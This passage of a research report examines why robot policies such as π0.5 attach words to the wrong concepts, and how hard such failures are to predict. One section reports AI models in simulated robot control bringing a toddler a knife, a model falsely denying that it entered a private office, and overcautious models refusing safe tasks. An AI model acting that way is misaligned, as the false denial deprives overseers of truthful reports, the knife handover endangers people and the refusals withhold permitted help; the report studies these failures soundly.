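Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities by choosing requests for which the places differed. OpenVLA-OFT went to the scene's usual target in all 100 attempts, so the new word had no visible effect on where it went. π0.5 went to the requested object's own usual place in 157 of 200 attempts, to the scene's usual target in 36, and to the requested object in two. The word therefore usually did control π0.5's arm, but by selecting a place instead of an object.

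### Strengthening the influence of the words

Two of the remedies start from the same piece of probability theory. With $o$ for the images, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action,

$$\pi(a\mid o,\ell)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid o)\;L(\ell\mid o,a)$$

The probability of an action depends on two factors: how likely the action is given the scene alone, and how well the instruction fits it. Suppose a policy has almost always picked up the ketchup in this scene, so the first factor favours ketchup over milk by 99 to 1. If the word "milk" favours the milk by 20 to 1, the policy will still pick up the ketchup 83% of the time, even though it has interpreted the word correctly. Squaring the second factor would raise the milk's chance from 17% to 80%.

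Fang and colleagues' counterfactual guidance applies this idea directly to movements by exaggerating the difference that the instruction makes. On LIBERO-CF, π0.5 completed 13.2% of requested tasks without guidance, 16.8% with it, and 21.7% when the guidance used the separate policy trained without instructions. On a real arm, the version with the separate policy raised the rate of contact with the requested object by an average of 9.4 percentage points and the success rate by 17.2.

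Developers of image generators that use similar guidance usually hide the text occasionally during training so that the model learns to work without an instruction. When Fang and colleagues did this with π0.5, its rate of contact with the requested object fell from 39.3% to 9.5% on one set of tasks, because the policy came to rely on the instruction even less.

Zhang and colleagues retested counterfactual guidance on three of the four parts of LIBERO-CF and also found an improvement, from 12.3% to 17.9% success for π0.5. But guidance didn't help when the requested object had moved, and it lowered success on the original LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%. When the soup had moved and butter was in the soup's usual place, the gripper closed on the soup first in 5 of 50 attempts with guidance, down from 21 without it, and most of the other attempts ended at the butter. This happens because guidance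 exaggerates the effect of the whole instruction, which strengthens both routes, the link to the object's usual place as well as the link to the object.

Their own method treats the routes separately. At each refinement step, the network computes an adjustment $v$ to the movement. Zhang and colleagues compute it again with each route blocked, which gives the contribution of the route through the image, $v_g$, and of the direct route, $v_d$. They then use

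$$\tilde{v}=v+a\,v_g-b\,v_d$$

with $a=5$ and $b=1$, so the direct route drops out and the route through the image counts for more. On LIBERO-Object tasks with the target moved, π0.5's success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, and success on the original tasks fell only slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. Some of the test attempts overlapped with those used to choose $a$ and $b$. On the ones that didn't, success still doubled, from 13.9% to 28.2%. There was no gain for the BBQ sauce, which is what one would expect if the method can only amplify a link the network already has. On LIBERO-CF it did about as well as counterfactual guidance, with 18.2% success.

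*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* builds the two factors into the training. It argues that robot data are lopsided, because a demonstration may contain hundreds of different images and movements but has only one instruction, so a network learns far more from images than from instructions. The paper's method, Bayesian factorization, first trains a model to propose actions from images alone, then trains another part to score those proposals against the instruction. For grasping, an existing model generates possible grasps for everything in view, and the language part only chooses among them.

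The paper reports that this policy follows unfamiliar instructions better than existing policies do. Results from APT, a related method by several of the same researchers, suggest that such gains may come with losses elsewhere. APT pretrains the part of the network that produces movements. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it went to the right object more often than π0.5 when the instruction changed (50.1% of attempts versus 44.6%), but less often when the object moved (54.9% versus 62.6%). APT is a different method, so this is only indirect evidence about factorization.

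A few well-chosen demonstrations can help as much as any of these methods. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a real arm with 20 demonstrations of the usual task in each scene and zero, one or two of each alternative. Over four alternative tasks, it succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 with one of each and 22 with two. Counterfactual guidance raised these figures to 8, 20 and 30. With even two demonstrations of an alternative, the scene no longer fully determines the action, so using the words helps the network predict which action was demonstrated.

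### Which reading survives

The representation probably fails in π0, whose activity doesn't link an object's name to its new position, and in π0.5 for a few objects such as the BBQ sauce. For most of the objects tested, the representation in π0.5 doesn't fail. The network links the name to the right part of the image, and that link affects how the arm moves.

π0.5 has two representations of the word "milk", one tied to the object in view and the other to a place on the table. The place representation usually has more influence on the arm, so the network encodes the object but often doesn't act on that encoding. The place representation is also a leaky abstraction, since it works only while nobody moves the milk. This report defines a concept as the pattern of choices a policy makes, and by that definition π0.5's concept of milk fails even though the network encodes the object. An engineer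 can get better behaviour out of π0.5 by adjusting how much each representation influences the arm, but would have to retrain π0.

Zhang and colleagues blocked the routes only in simulation and only in π0 and π0.5. The same behaviour appeared in real-robot trials of target replacement, but nobody has yet shown that competition between the routes causes it there.

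## Why these failures are hard to predict

The experiments on π0.5 explain why a robot reaches for the place where the milk used to stand, but researchers ran them after robots had already made that mistake. Predicting such an error beforehand is harder. The argument that it is hard has five premises:

1. The training data leave open which features the network uses.
2. Held-out tests from the same source can't tell the possible rules apart.
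3. The situations that would tell them apart are too numerous to try.
4. The policy's own confidence doesn't reliably mark those situations.
5. People fill the gap with their own concepts and expect a robot's competence to extend as a person's would.

The argument has to cover the policy's own confidence estimates and human common sense because people might hope to use either to predict failures if testing can't.

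### What the data and held-out tests leave open

In the wiping example, several rules fit the same demonstrations, and D'Amour and colleagues found this kind of underspecification in real image classifiers. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues report related evidence from robot policies in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). They fine-tuned two copies of a policy on the same demonstrations in different orders. The copies proposed different movements, and they tended to disagree more on tasks the policy did badly. The demonstrations therefore did not determine what the network would do, although this doesn't show that the copies identified objects by different cues.

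The premise about held-out tests follows from Bayes' rule. For two rules $A$ and $B$ and test results $D$,

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}$$

If two rules pick the right object in every scene the training distribution can produce, they make any set of test results from that distribution equally likely, so even a million trials leave the odds between them unchanged. If the rules differ in a few rare scenes, testing can tell them apart, but slowly.

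A policy can score near the top of a benchmark even when the rules it has learned are imperfect. Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) note in *MolmoSpaces*, a large collection of simulated homes and other buildings for testing robots, that leading policies are already near the top score on several established tasks. Those tasks therefore reveal little about how the policies still differ.

### Counting the untried combinations

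Suppose that in every training scene the sponge is yellow, soft and left of the sink, and nothing else has any of those properties. Every object then has all three cues or none. Three cues allow eight combinations, so training leaves six untried, such as something soft and yellow on the right. For $k$ cues that always coincide, the number of untried combinations is

$$2^k-2$$

which is 1,022 for ten cues and 1,048,574 for 20.

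Despite these large numbers, a few tests can be enough if the engineer knows what kind of rule the network learned. If the engineer knows the ten cues and that the network relies on exactly one of them, four well-chosen tests will identify it, because four yes-or-no results can distinguish 16 possibilities. But if the network might follow any rule, $2^{1022}$ rules fit the training data, and each test eliminates only half of those that remain. After 1,000 tests, more than four million would be left. Real networks fall between these cases because training tends to favour simple functions, but the engineer doesn't know how simple the learned rule is.

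A physical robot could also try all 1,022 combinations in 34 hours at two minutes each, though testing every combination of 20 cues would take about four years. Simulation is faster, and each *MolmoSpaces* task comes with about 2,000 test cases.

Nobody has a complete list of cues, which is a more serious obstacle. Tsotsos and Luo cite an estimate that there are at least $1.5\times10^{25}$ discernibly different images, about 18 orders of magnitude more than ImageNet contains. Most of the differences don't matter to a robot looking for a sponge, but a tester has to know which ones don't matter before leaving them out. The mirrored tabletop that caused several policies to fail would not have been included in any count of combinations until somebody thought of it.

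### Whether the policy's confidence gives a warning

If a policy's confidence dropped whenever it was about to make a mistake, much of this testing would be unnecessary. Confidence $C$ is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of success:

$$\Pr(\text{success}\mid C=c)=c$$

For example, a robot should succeed in 80% of the attempts to which it assigns 80% confidence.

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured this for four policies in LIBERO simulations, with 500 attempts for each combination of policy and task group. These policies choose movements as tokens and assign a probability to every possible token. Zollo and Zemel calculated a policy's confidence, usually before the robot moved, as the average probability of the tokens it chose.

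The robot's confidence matched its success fairly well in several settings, but the match varied between policies and even between parts of a movement, such as turning the wrist and closing the gripper. In the settings tracked most closely, the match improved until about halfway through the task and then levelled off or got worse. The confidence score measures certainty about the next movement, so it can stay high after the robot has made a mistake it can't undo. The score sometimes gives a useful warning. In one failed attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, the score dropped before the robot knocked the bottle over and then stayed low.

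Most of these tasks resembled the policies' training, so the study provides little evidence about unfamiliar scenes. Römer and colleagues used less familiar tasks, with seven of the ten absent from the policies' initial fine-tuning. They measured how well various scores ranked the tasks by success as fine-tuning continued. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship, two standard measures of confidence in language tokens scored only 0.10 and −0.04 for SmolVLA.

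Disagreement between two copies of the policy did much better, with 0.71. To measure it, Römer and colleagues start both copies from the same random numbers and compare the adjustments, $v^{(1)}$ and $v^{(2)}$, that they make while refining those numbers into a movement. In simplified form, the score is

$$u=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_s \frac{s}{1-s}\,\big\|v_s^{(1)}-v_s^{(2)}\big\|^2\Big]$$

where $s$ rises from 0 towards 1 as the movement takes shape, so later disagreements count more. For two other policies, X-VLA and FastWAM, the score ranked tasks less well, at 0.53 and 0.44.

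They also used disagreement as an alarm while the robot was working, including in scenes with unfamiliar objects. The alarm stayed off for 81% of successes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of that share and the share of failures it caught, was 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. This implies that it caught only about 63% of failures.

Checking for disagreement also misses errors that both copies share. If both have learned to pick up whatever is yellow, both will direct the arm to the cheese and the alarm will not go off. The method should work best on errors that depend on chance in training and worst on shortcuts that the training data lead every copy to learn.

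A network's internal activity may signal a coming failure even when its proposed movements don't. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut OpenVLA's successes from 57 to 17 in 100 attempts. They measured how much its proposed movements changed when they jittered the image slightly. That measure ranked a moment shortly before a failure above one from earlier in a failed attempt 49.6% of the time, no better than chance. A probe of the network's internal activity ranked the moment before the failure higher 97.2% of the time.

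However, Mahato and Ren had trained the probe on the same tasks and starting positions. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the figure fell to 68.9%. With undisturbed images, the probe raised an average of 3.32 alarms per attempt. Some of those alarms may have been justified, since the policy failed 43 of 100 undisturbed attempts, but an operator would soon ignore them. *SAFECAST* (2026), which presents a failure detector, notes that alarm thresholds set on ordinary runs can become unreliable when the images or the wording change, so the alarm may be least dependable in unfamiliar scenes, where people most need it.

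Even models that can answer in words often don't decline a doubtful instruction. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested vision-language models as robot planners and examined cases in which GPT 5.4 should have abstained. In 964 cases it chose one plausible target for an ambiguous instruction without asking, and in 430 it invented a target that the scene didn't support. Raising the reasoning level made models worse at abstaining.

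Confidence and related signals are worth having because they carry some information about failure, but they miss too many failures to replace testing.

### What people expect

Someone who has watched a robot wipe a table correctly a hundred times will probably expect it to leave cheese alone, because a person who could do the first would also do the second. The best evidence about such expectations comes from research on language models. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them its answer to a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples from 79 kinds of task, including arithmetic, law and moral philosophy.

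Most randomly paired questions changed nobody's estimate, so Vafa and colleagues concentrated on pairs that were likely to. People revised their estimates consistently enough that a small language model trained on the survey could predict which pairs would change them, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The models often didn't perform as people expected. After Llama-2 correctly answered an economics question about saving and spending, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the sum wrong. It also tracked one player's position through a series of swaps in a football match, then failed on an almost identical question about another player.

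To measure the cost of such misjudgments, Vafa and colleagues scored each pair of questions by

$$\ell_\alpha=y\,b+\alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here $b$ is the person's expectation that the model will answer correctly, $y$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for trusting a wrong answer. Setting $\alpha=1$ suits someone who will use a model that is more likely right than wrong, and at that setting GPT-4 scored best of eight models, at 0.569. Setting $\alpha=99$ suits someone who insists on 99% certainty. At that setting GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca scored best, at 0.392.

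That last difference is tiny, and the expectations used to calculate it came from the small language model, not directly from people, but the logic behind it is sound. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. People may use the first only for arithmetic and the second for all three subjects. If they ask the second model about each subject equally often, it will be wrong a third of the time, while the less capable model will never be wrong.

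Those models are out of date, but people may still judge newer ones the same way. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) used 414 school mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success was uncorrelated with how hard people found them. People still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems that are harder for humans, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's performance.

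In a second experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The human was better at the easy problems and the AI at the hard ones, so the best strategy was to use both. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it both kinds of problem. When the experimenters presented it as a "black box", only 15% did. This suggests that a humanlike appearance encourages people to judge an AI by human standards, which may matter for robots with faces and voices.

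There is less direct evidence about robots than about language models. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) recruited 112 people online to judge robots from published test results. Participants sensibly trusted a robot more when its success rate was higher, and they felt better informed when they also read descriptions of failures. But feeling informed doesn't show that people can predict correctly, so it is only a plausible inference that they misjudge robots as they misjudge language models.

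### Counting words in the training data

The strongest objection to this argument is that many failures follow from simple statistics of the training data. Robots reached for places where objects had always stood during training, and π0 picked up marker pens, which were common in its fine-tuning data. If these cases are typical, an engineer could predict failures by counting what appears in the training data instead of testing a thousand combinations.

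Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. They tested π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 in simulated homes. The models had been fine-tuned on DROID, a dataset of real robot demonstrations, and had no further training for the benchmark. When the task was to pick up an object, they varied how common the instruction's verb phrase was in DROID. π0's success rate was within 1% of that of its successor, π0.5, when the phrasing was common, but the gap was 14% with other phrasing.

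Moving the arm's starting position away from DROID's default also lowered π0.5's success rate. Covering the camera on the robot's wrist reduced it to 2%, whereas covering the outside camera reduced it only to 20%. Policies' success rates at picking things up in the simulator correlated strongly (0.96) with their results in 752 real trials, so the simulator is a reasonable guide to real robots. But the correlation only reflects how policies compare overall, and doesn't show that real robots are equally sensitive to wording.

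### Prediction or explanation afterwards

Researchers can sometimes predict a model's behavior from its training statistics. Xing and colleagues could predict what a robot relying on camera viewpoint would do because they had created the correlation between viewpoint and instruction themselves and knew which feature to test.

In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim and colleagues chose phrases by their frequency and then measured success, so a prediction that rare wording would reduce success could have failed. The same reasoning suggests that unfamiliar lighting should also reduce success, but changing the brightness made little difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because the policies' training included images with artificially altered appearance. This is a good explanation, but they offered it after seeing the result. Predicting the result would have required knowing how the developers had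 processed the training images as well as what the images showed.

The frequency of a phrase also did not determine how much it would hurt a policy's performance. Rare wording hurt π0 more than π0.5, although Kim and colleagues assume that both had similar fine-tuning data. They conclude that the earlier policies are weak because of how they process language, and leave other tasks for later work. Counting phrases in DROID could have shown which instructions were risky, but not which policy would cope with them.

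In the test with red and blue objects, an engineer who knew that red had always been the lower object in training could have predicted errors when red was on top. But the engineer could not have predicted that the same correlation would cause a different pattern of errors in each of the three policies.

Access to the data is also a problem. A developer can count the verbs in the written instructions, but a robot's owner may not have those instructions. Even Kim and colleagues had to assume what the fine-tuning data contained. Someone would have to suspect that position mattered, then label the positions of objects in the images, to discover that the sponge was usually left of the sink. It is much easier to know what to count after a failure, such as the robot taking the cheese.

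The objection therefore weakens the premise about untried combinations more than the others. Testers can use statistics to find rare wordings or unusual positions instead of trying combinations blindly, but the statistics don't show which cues in the data a particular network has learned to use.

### Rates and individual failures

It is easier to predict how often a kind of failure will occur than to predict the next failure. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) tested two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, both fine-tuned on 40 LIBERO tasks, on 90 other tasks. One person sorted the failures into four kinds, instruction by instruction, and the proportions were nearly the same for both policies. In 25% of cases for OpenVLA-OFT and 22% for π0.5, the robot picked the wrong object even though the instruction named the right one directly.

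*Body and Soul* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to guide an existing policy, estimates that the robot chose the wrong target in 24% of failures. The close agreement may be partly luck, because the two papers define and count these errors differently. A kitchen full of similar bottles would presumably produce a higher share. But a developer who tested a robot in a representative sample of kitchens could estimate the rate even if they couldn't list the objects the robot would confuse.

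The argument shows that it is hard to predict which failures will occur, but not that it is hard to predict whether any will. Suppose a household robot picks the wrong object once in 1,000 tasks and does 20 tasks a day. If the errors are independent, its owner should expect about seven in the first year, and the chance of none is less than one in 1,000. But the owner can't tell from the error rate which objects will be involved.

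## Whether more data and larger models remove these failures

One view is that more data and larger models will close the gap between a network's concepts and human ones, because a larger and more varied training set contains fewer coincidences for the network to rely on, such as sponges that are nearly always yellow. The other view is that errors will disappear from common scenes but turn up in rarer ones or in another part of the system. The failure rate would fall in either case, so success rates alone can't show which view is right.

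### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Adcock (2026), chief executive of the humanoid robot company Figure, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its new policy, Helix 2.5. Figure chose the tasks and ran the test itself. The Chinese outlet GeekPark (极客公园) reports the results in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026).

| Task | What counted as success | Successes in 140 attempts |
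|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet in the required positions | 94 (67%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 (62%) |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 (40%) |

That makes 237 successes in 420 attempts, or 56%. An attempt also failed if it ran out of time or if a person had to step in for safety. These criteria are strict, since a robot clearing a room of 14 toys would need about a 94% chance of success with each toy, independent of the others, to clear the whole room 40% of the time.

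In the test Figure calls "zero-shot", only the homes and objects were new to the policy, which had learned all three tasks from data collected elsewhere. Tencent Tech's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that an AI model and human reviewers checked that the test objects didn't appear in that data.

The best evidence for scale comes from comparing Helix 2.5 with a second policy that had the same design and task data but no pretraining, and that succeeded in only about 9% of attempts. Helix 2.5's pretraining used Index, a collection of videos that people film of themselves doing everyday activities. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that every 1,000 hours contain 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments. None of the three test tasks made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data, so practice at those tasks is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

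The test provides less evidence about whether the robot has human concepts of objects. It didn't require the robot to fetch one toy and leave another, which π0.5 and other policies failed to do in target replacement. The reported criterion for tidying is that every toy ends up in the basket, so a robot could meet it by putting away every small object on the floor, including things that aren't toys, such as keys. The success rate also doesn't show how many of the 183 failures involved a wrong object rather than another mistake, such as dropping a towel.

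The Chinese technology site ifanr regrets, in *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), that a robot test in 30 unfamiliar homes included only three tasks, and it doubts that rented homes contain all the mess of daily life, such as charging cables in the sofa.

Two people in the industry were more critical. Tony Zhao, who runs the competing company Sunday Robotics, said that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization. Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoid robots, argued that the figures prove imitation learning cannot generalize, because a system that generalizes would work every time in a new place. Most people would not meet that standard either. The rise in the success rate from 9% to 56% is clear evidence that what the network learned from the videos carried over to new homes, although a robot that fails in 44% of attempts is of limited use.

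### A predictable curve

Figure also trained four models on different amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest. The model's error in predicting the robot's next action fell with each doubling. Figure used the three smaller runs to forecast the error of the fourth and missed by only 0.54% of the range that the error curve covered. GeekPark writes that such a curve is attractive to investors because it suggests that a company can buy improvement at a known price. Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing power.

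However, the curve measures how well a model predicts actions, which can improve without the robot behaving better. The policy that jittered in place in the BEHAVIOR Challenge predicted held-out demonstrations very well. There are only two data points for task completion, 9% without the pretraining and 56% with it. The experiment kept model size fixed, as Tencent Tech notes, so it can't show that larger models would do better.

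Adding variety probably also brings diminishing returns. If two laboratories each have 16 viewpoints and 16 tasks, then $C=16$ in Xing and colleagues' formula for their pooled data, $4/(C+4)$, and the link between viewpoint and task is 0.2. But $C$ is in bits, so doubling the number of viewpoints or tasks in one laboratory adds only 1 to it. Halving the link to 0.1 requires $C=36$, which takes five doublings of all four numbers, to 512 viewpoints and 512 tasks in each laboratory. Increasing the overlap between the sources is an easier way to weaken the link. Index may have more overlap than robot datasets, because people in many homes film the same chores.

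### Recombining skills

If a policy has only stored a movement for each familiar scene, it should fail when a task combines familiar skills in a new way. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence released π0.7, a successor to π0.5, with evidence that it sometimes succeeds at such tasks. Ai, Amin and colleagues report in *π0.7* that the policy folded a T-shirt using a type of robot for which it had no laundry training data. It did as well as expert operators on their first attempts at controlling that robot remotely.

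In another example, the robot loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, an appliance it had not been taught to use, while a person coached it one step at a time. The robot combined the movements, but the person first worked out which ones to combine. The team could then use the recorded coaching to train a higher-level policy to give the steps instead.

π0.7 is not especially large, with about five billion adjustable numbers. Ai and colleagues attribute its abilities to varied data with detailed labels. The data include failed attempts, and people marked the segments in which the robot made a mistake, such as doing the wrong subtask. Without such labels, a network that trains on failures learns to reproduce them. With the labels, engineers can ask for the kind of behaviour that went with high-quality attempts.

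The policy can also receive a picture of what the scene should look like a few moments later. For "wipe the table", this might show the gripper holding a sponge. Ai and colleagues find that a picture often specifies the goal more clearly than words do. A separate image generator, trained on far more varied images than any robot has recorded, produces the picture.

This could prevent many wrong choices, but the policy then depends on the image generator to interpret "sponge" correctly. If the generator draws the gripper around the cheese, a policy that follows the picture well will pick up the cheese. Vo and colleagues' system for picking out groceries also depended on a second model. Relying on a second model is worthwhile if it makes fewer mistakes, which is likely for common objects.

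### General models in charge of a robot

Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, go further and remove the vision-language-action model. They connected GPT Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, to a humanoid robot in a kitchen that was new to the robot. The robot first explores the room and saves what it records. Astra then chooses a skill from a library and selects its target in the camera image. The skills include walking to a place, picking up an object and opening a drawer. If a skill fails, the robot reports the failure and Astra can choose again.

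In one demonstration, a person asked the robot to gather the coffee bags and throw away the milk and orange juice cartons that had gone bad. In another, the person had forgotten some medicine, and the robot found it in a drawer that was out of view when the person asked. Astra had no training data from this kitchen, so it can't have learned a habit of reaching for the place where the milk always stood. Its knowledge of milk comes from much broader data. Astra's performance also fell far less than that of the robot policies when Liu and colleagues added mirrors.

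Two demonstrations show that the system can do these things, but not how often it does. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports success rates for a related arrangement in simulation. Its benchmark, AA-Robotics-Sim, gave nine general models control of a humanoid in ten tasks. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep the notes and code it wrote. The test then used ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

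GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Results varied widely between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, and Astra also succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. In 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher. No model got any laundry into the washing machine and left it there.

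A person who could do sums on an abacus could easily put a shirt in a washing machine, so human expectations are again a poor guide. The difficulty is probably physical, because limp cloth is hard to handle with three-fingered hands, and models that can find a checkmate presumably have an adequate concept of laundry. If so, general models fail less often at recognizing what an instruction refers to, but still fail at controlling the body.

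How much of the second kind of failure remains also depends on what the model has to control. HomeBody supplies ready-made skills, whereas the models in AA-Robotics-Sim had to write their own code to move the robot. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) varies the controls, from direct motor commands to higher-level instructions.

### Safe in text, unsafe in a simulated home

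The strongest evidence that scale changes where these failures occur comes from models that can give the right answer in words. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. Each model was given every scenario both as a written hypothetical and as a simulation in which it controlled a robot and had to find out for itself what was there.

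The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but when they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

These two results need different explanations. When a written description mentions a toddler and a knife, the model doesn't have to recognize either one. A model controlling a robot has to recognize both from sensor data, and if it fails, it can still bring the knife even if it answers written questions about knives and children well. That would be a leaky abstraction in this report's sense, because "it knows not to give knives to toddlers" would predict the model's behavior in text but not when it controls a robot. The count of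 30 doesn't establish what happened in each run. Haiku might have mistaken the knife for something else, overlooked who was receiving it, or recognized both and continued anyway.

The denial about the office is a false report. The robot may have entered the room because the model mistook its location, but by the time the model answered, it at least suspected the truth. Better vision would not fix this, and might even make the model more certain of the truth it conceals. Even if the model's concept $f(x)$ matched the human concept $h(x)$ perfectly, the answer would still be dishonest. The figure of 62 combines runs in which the model knew the truth with runs in which it only suspected it, and the first kind is clearly worse.

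Haiku, a small model, made a physical error, and Fable, a much more capable one, gave a false account. These are only two examples, from different scenarios, so they can't show that false accounts replace physical errors as models become more capable.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the experiments to bring out failures, and they caution that the numbers don't reflect real-world rates. Haiku's result, for example, doesn't mean that a robot running it would hand a toddler a knife three times in ten. Comparing the text and robot results is more informative than either number alone, because the models and situations were the same and only the form changed.

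The simulation itself could explain some of the difference. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a benchmark of household hazards, found that agents often called a simulated baby a doll and went on with the task. That conclusion is understandable in a simulator, so the benchmark tells each agent that the home and everything in the images are real. A model that correctly infers that no child is present may behave differently in a real home, so its response to a simulated knife is harder to interpret.

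*SayDo* (2026), another comparison of text and robot control, also found large differences in how often open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) acted unsafely. But its models mostly noticed the hazard. In this they resemble π0.5, whose network encoded the requested milk while the arm went elsewhere. One possible reason is that safety training covers conversations much better than robot control. *SayDo* offers this only as a plausible explanation, because it tested the models' behaviour and did not examine their internals.

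The more cautious models in *SayDo* had a different problem. GPT models, and to a lesser degree Claude Fable 5.2, seemed to be cautious in certain kinds of scenes even when there was no real danger or they could have helped safely. They appear to use the kind of scene as a shortcut for judging danger. A model that refuses to touch any knife will never give one to a toddler, but it can't chop an onion either, and its safety record would be weak evidence that it can tell the two situations apart.

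These studies reach different conclusions about the cause. If models fail to recognize the toddler, better perception should help. If they recognize the toddler and bring the knife anyway, developers need to train them on control tasks or add a check on the robot's commands. Larger models would probably help more with the first problem than the second.

### Does the world favour human concepts?

The hope that more data and larger models will remove these failures rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different learning systems converge on the same concepts because of how the world is structured. If it is true, more data should bring a network's concepts closer to human ones.

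John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has developed the hypothesis furthest. He starts by observing that most details of a system make no difference at a distance. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, capture almost everything about them that matters across the room. Anything that predicts the gas's effects, whether a person or a neural network, benefits from tracking those quantities. The concepts of a sponge and a table would be summaries of the same sort.

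Wentworth and a collaborator, David Lorell, have turned part of this into mathematics. In a simplified version, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of an object, such as its left and right halves, and let $\Lambda$ be a summary of it. The summary is natural if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Lambda=f(X_1)=g(X_2)$$

The first condition is that the summary captures everything the parts have in common, so once you know it, you can learn nothing more about one half from the other. The second is that you can work out the summary from either half alone.

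Suppose a second learner has a summary, $\Lambda'$, that meets the same conditions, so it too can be worked out from either half. Once $\Lambda$ is known, the halves are independent, so the two answers for $\Lambda'$ worked out from them must be independent too. Those answers must also always agree, which can happen only if there is just one possible answer, so $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. The same argument works in reverse, so the two summaries carry the same information.

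This result assumes that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have the same distribution for both learners, so it doesn't guarantee that their summaries will still agree in a kitchen unlike anything in the training data.

Wentworth also claims that violations of an abstraction should be detectable, and the two conditions suggest how. If one half of an object looks like a sponge and the other has a printed label and a sell-by date, a system that compares the halves can tell that its summary no longer fits. A robot could then stop and ask. But the system has to examine the features that differ. A policy that uses only colour would miss the mismatch, because both halves of the cheese packet are equally yellow. The alarms described earlier give the claim mixed support, since the one based on disagreement between two copies of a policy caught only about 63% of failures.

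According to Wentworth, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, takes the contrary view and expects an AI's internal concepts to be fundamentally alien to human ones, at least where it matters most. If so, a network could work in thousands of homes while using concepts that no person would recognize, and its good record would offer little reassurance about how it would behave in an unfamiliar situation. More scale might even make its concepts stranger, as the network found ways to predict the world that people never have.

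The machine learning researcher Nora Belrose objects that the hypothesis is too unclear to test. Its usual wording supports her objection, because it predicts that a "wide variety" of systems will learn "approximately" the same concepts without specifying how wide or how approximate. If a network's concept of a sponge matches ours for 99 objects in 100 but fails on a piece of cheese, both supporters and critics could cite the result as evidence. The mathematical version is more precise, but somebody still has to decide which parts of the world count as $X_1$ and $X_2$, and how closely a real network must meet the conditions.

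Some findings fit the idea of convergence. Physical Intelligence compared how its models represent videos of people and recordings of robots. With little or no pretraining, the features for the two were very different. With more pretraining on varied robot data, they lined up, even though the videos of people were added only in fine-tuning and were the same for every model. So the larger robot dataset led the network to represent a human hand and a gripper similarly when they did similar things. But this comparison was between two kinds of data inside one network, not between the network's features and human concepts, and it relied on two-dimensional plots, which can exaggerate or hide distances.

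Even if the hypothesis is true, the failures in this report may still occur. The robots in the experiments relied on an object's place, whether it was higher or lower than another object, or possibly its colour. These are all concepts that people have, and ones like "yellow" and "left of the sink" are useful summaries of the world. The network attached the word "sponge" to the wrong concept. A network could therefore learn every concept that people have and still wipe the table with cheese instead of a sponge, if its demonstrations never required it to connect the word to the right concept.

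This diagnosis is more hopeful than Yudkowsky's because a wrong connection is easier to repair than an alien concept. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, π0.5 succeeded at the alternative tasks more than half the time after just two demonstrations of each. This also suggests that having the right kind of data matters more than having a lot of it.

### Reading a falling failure rate

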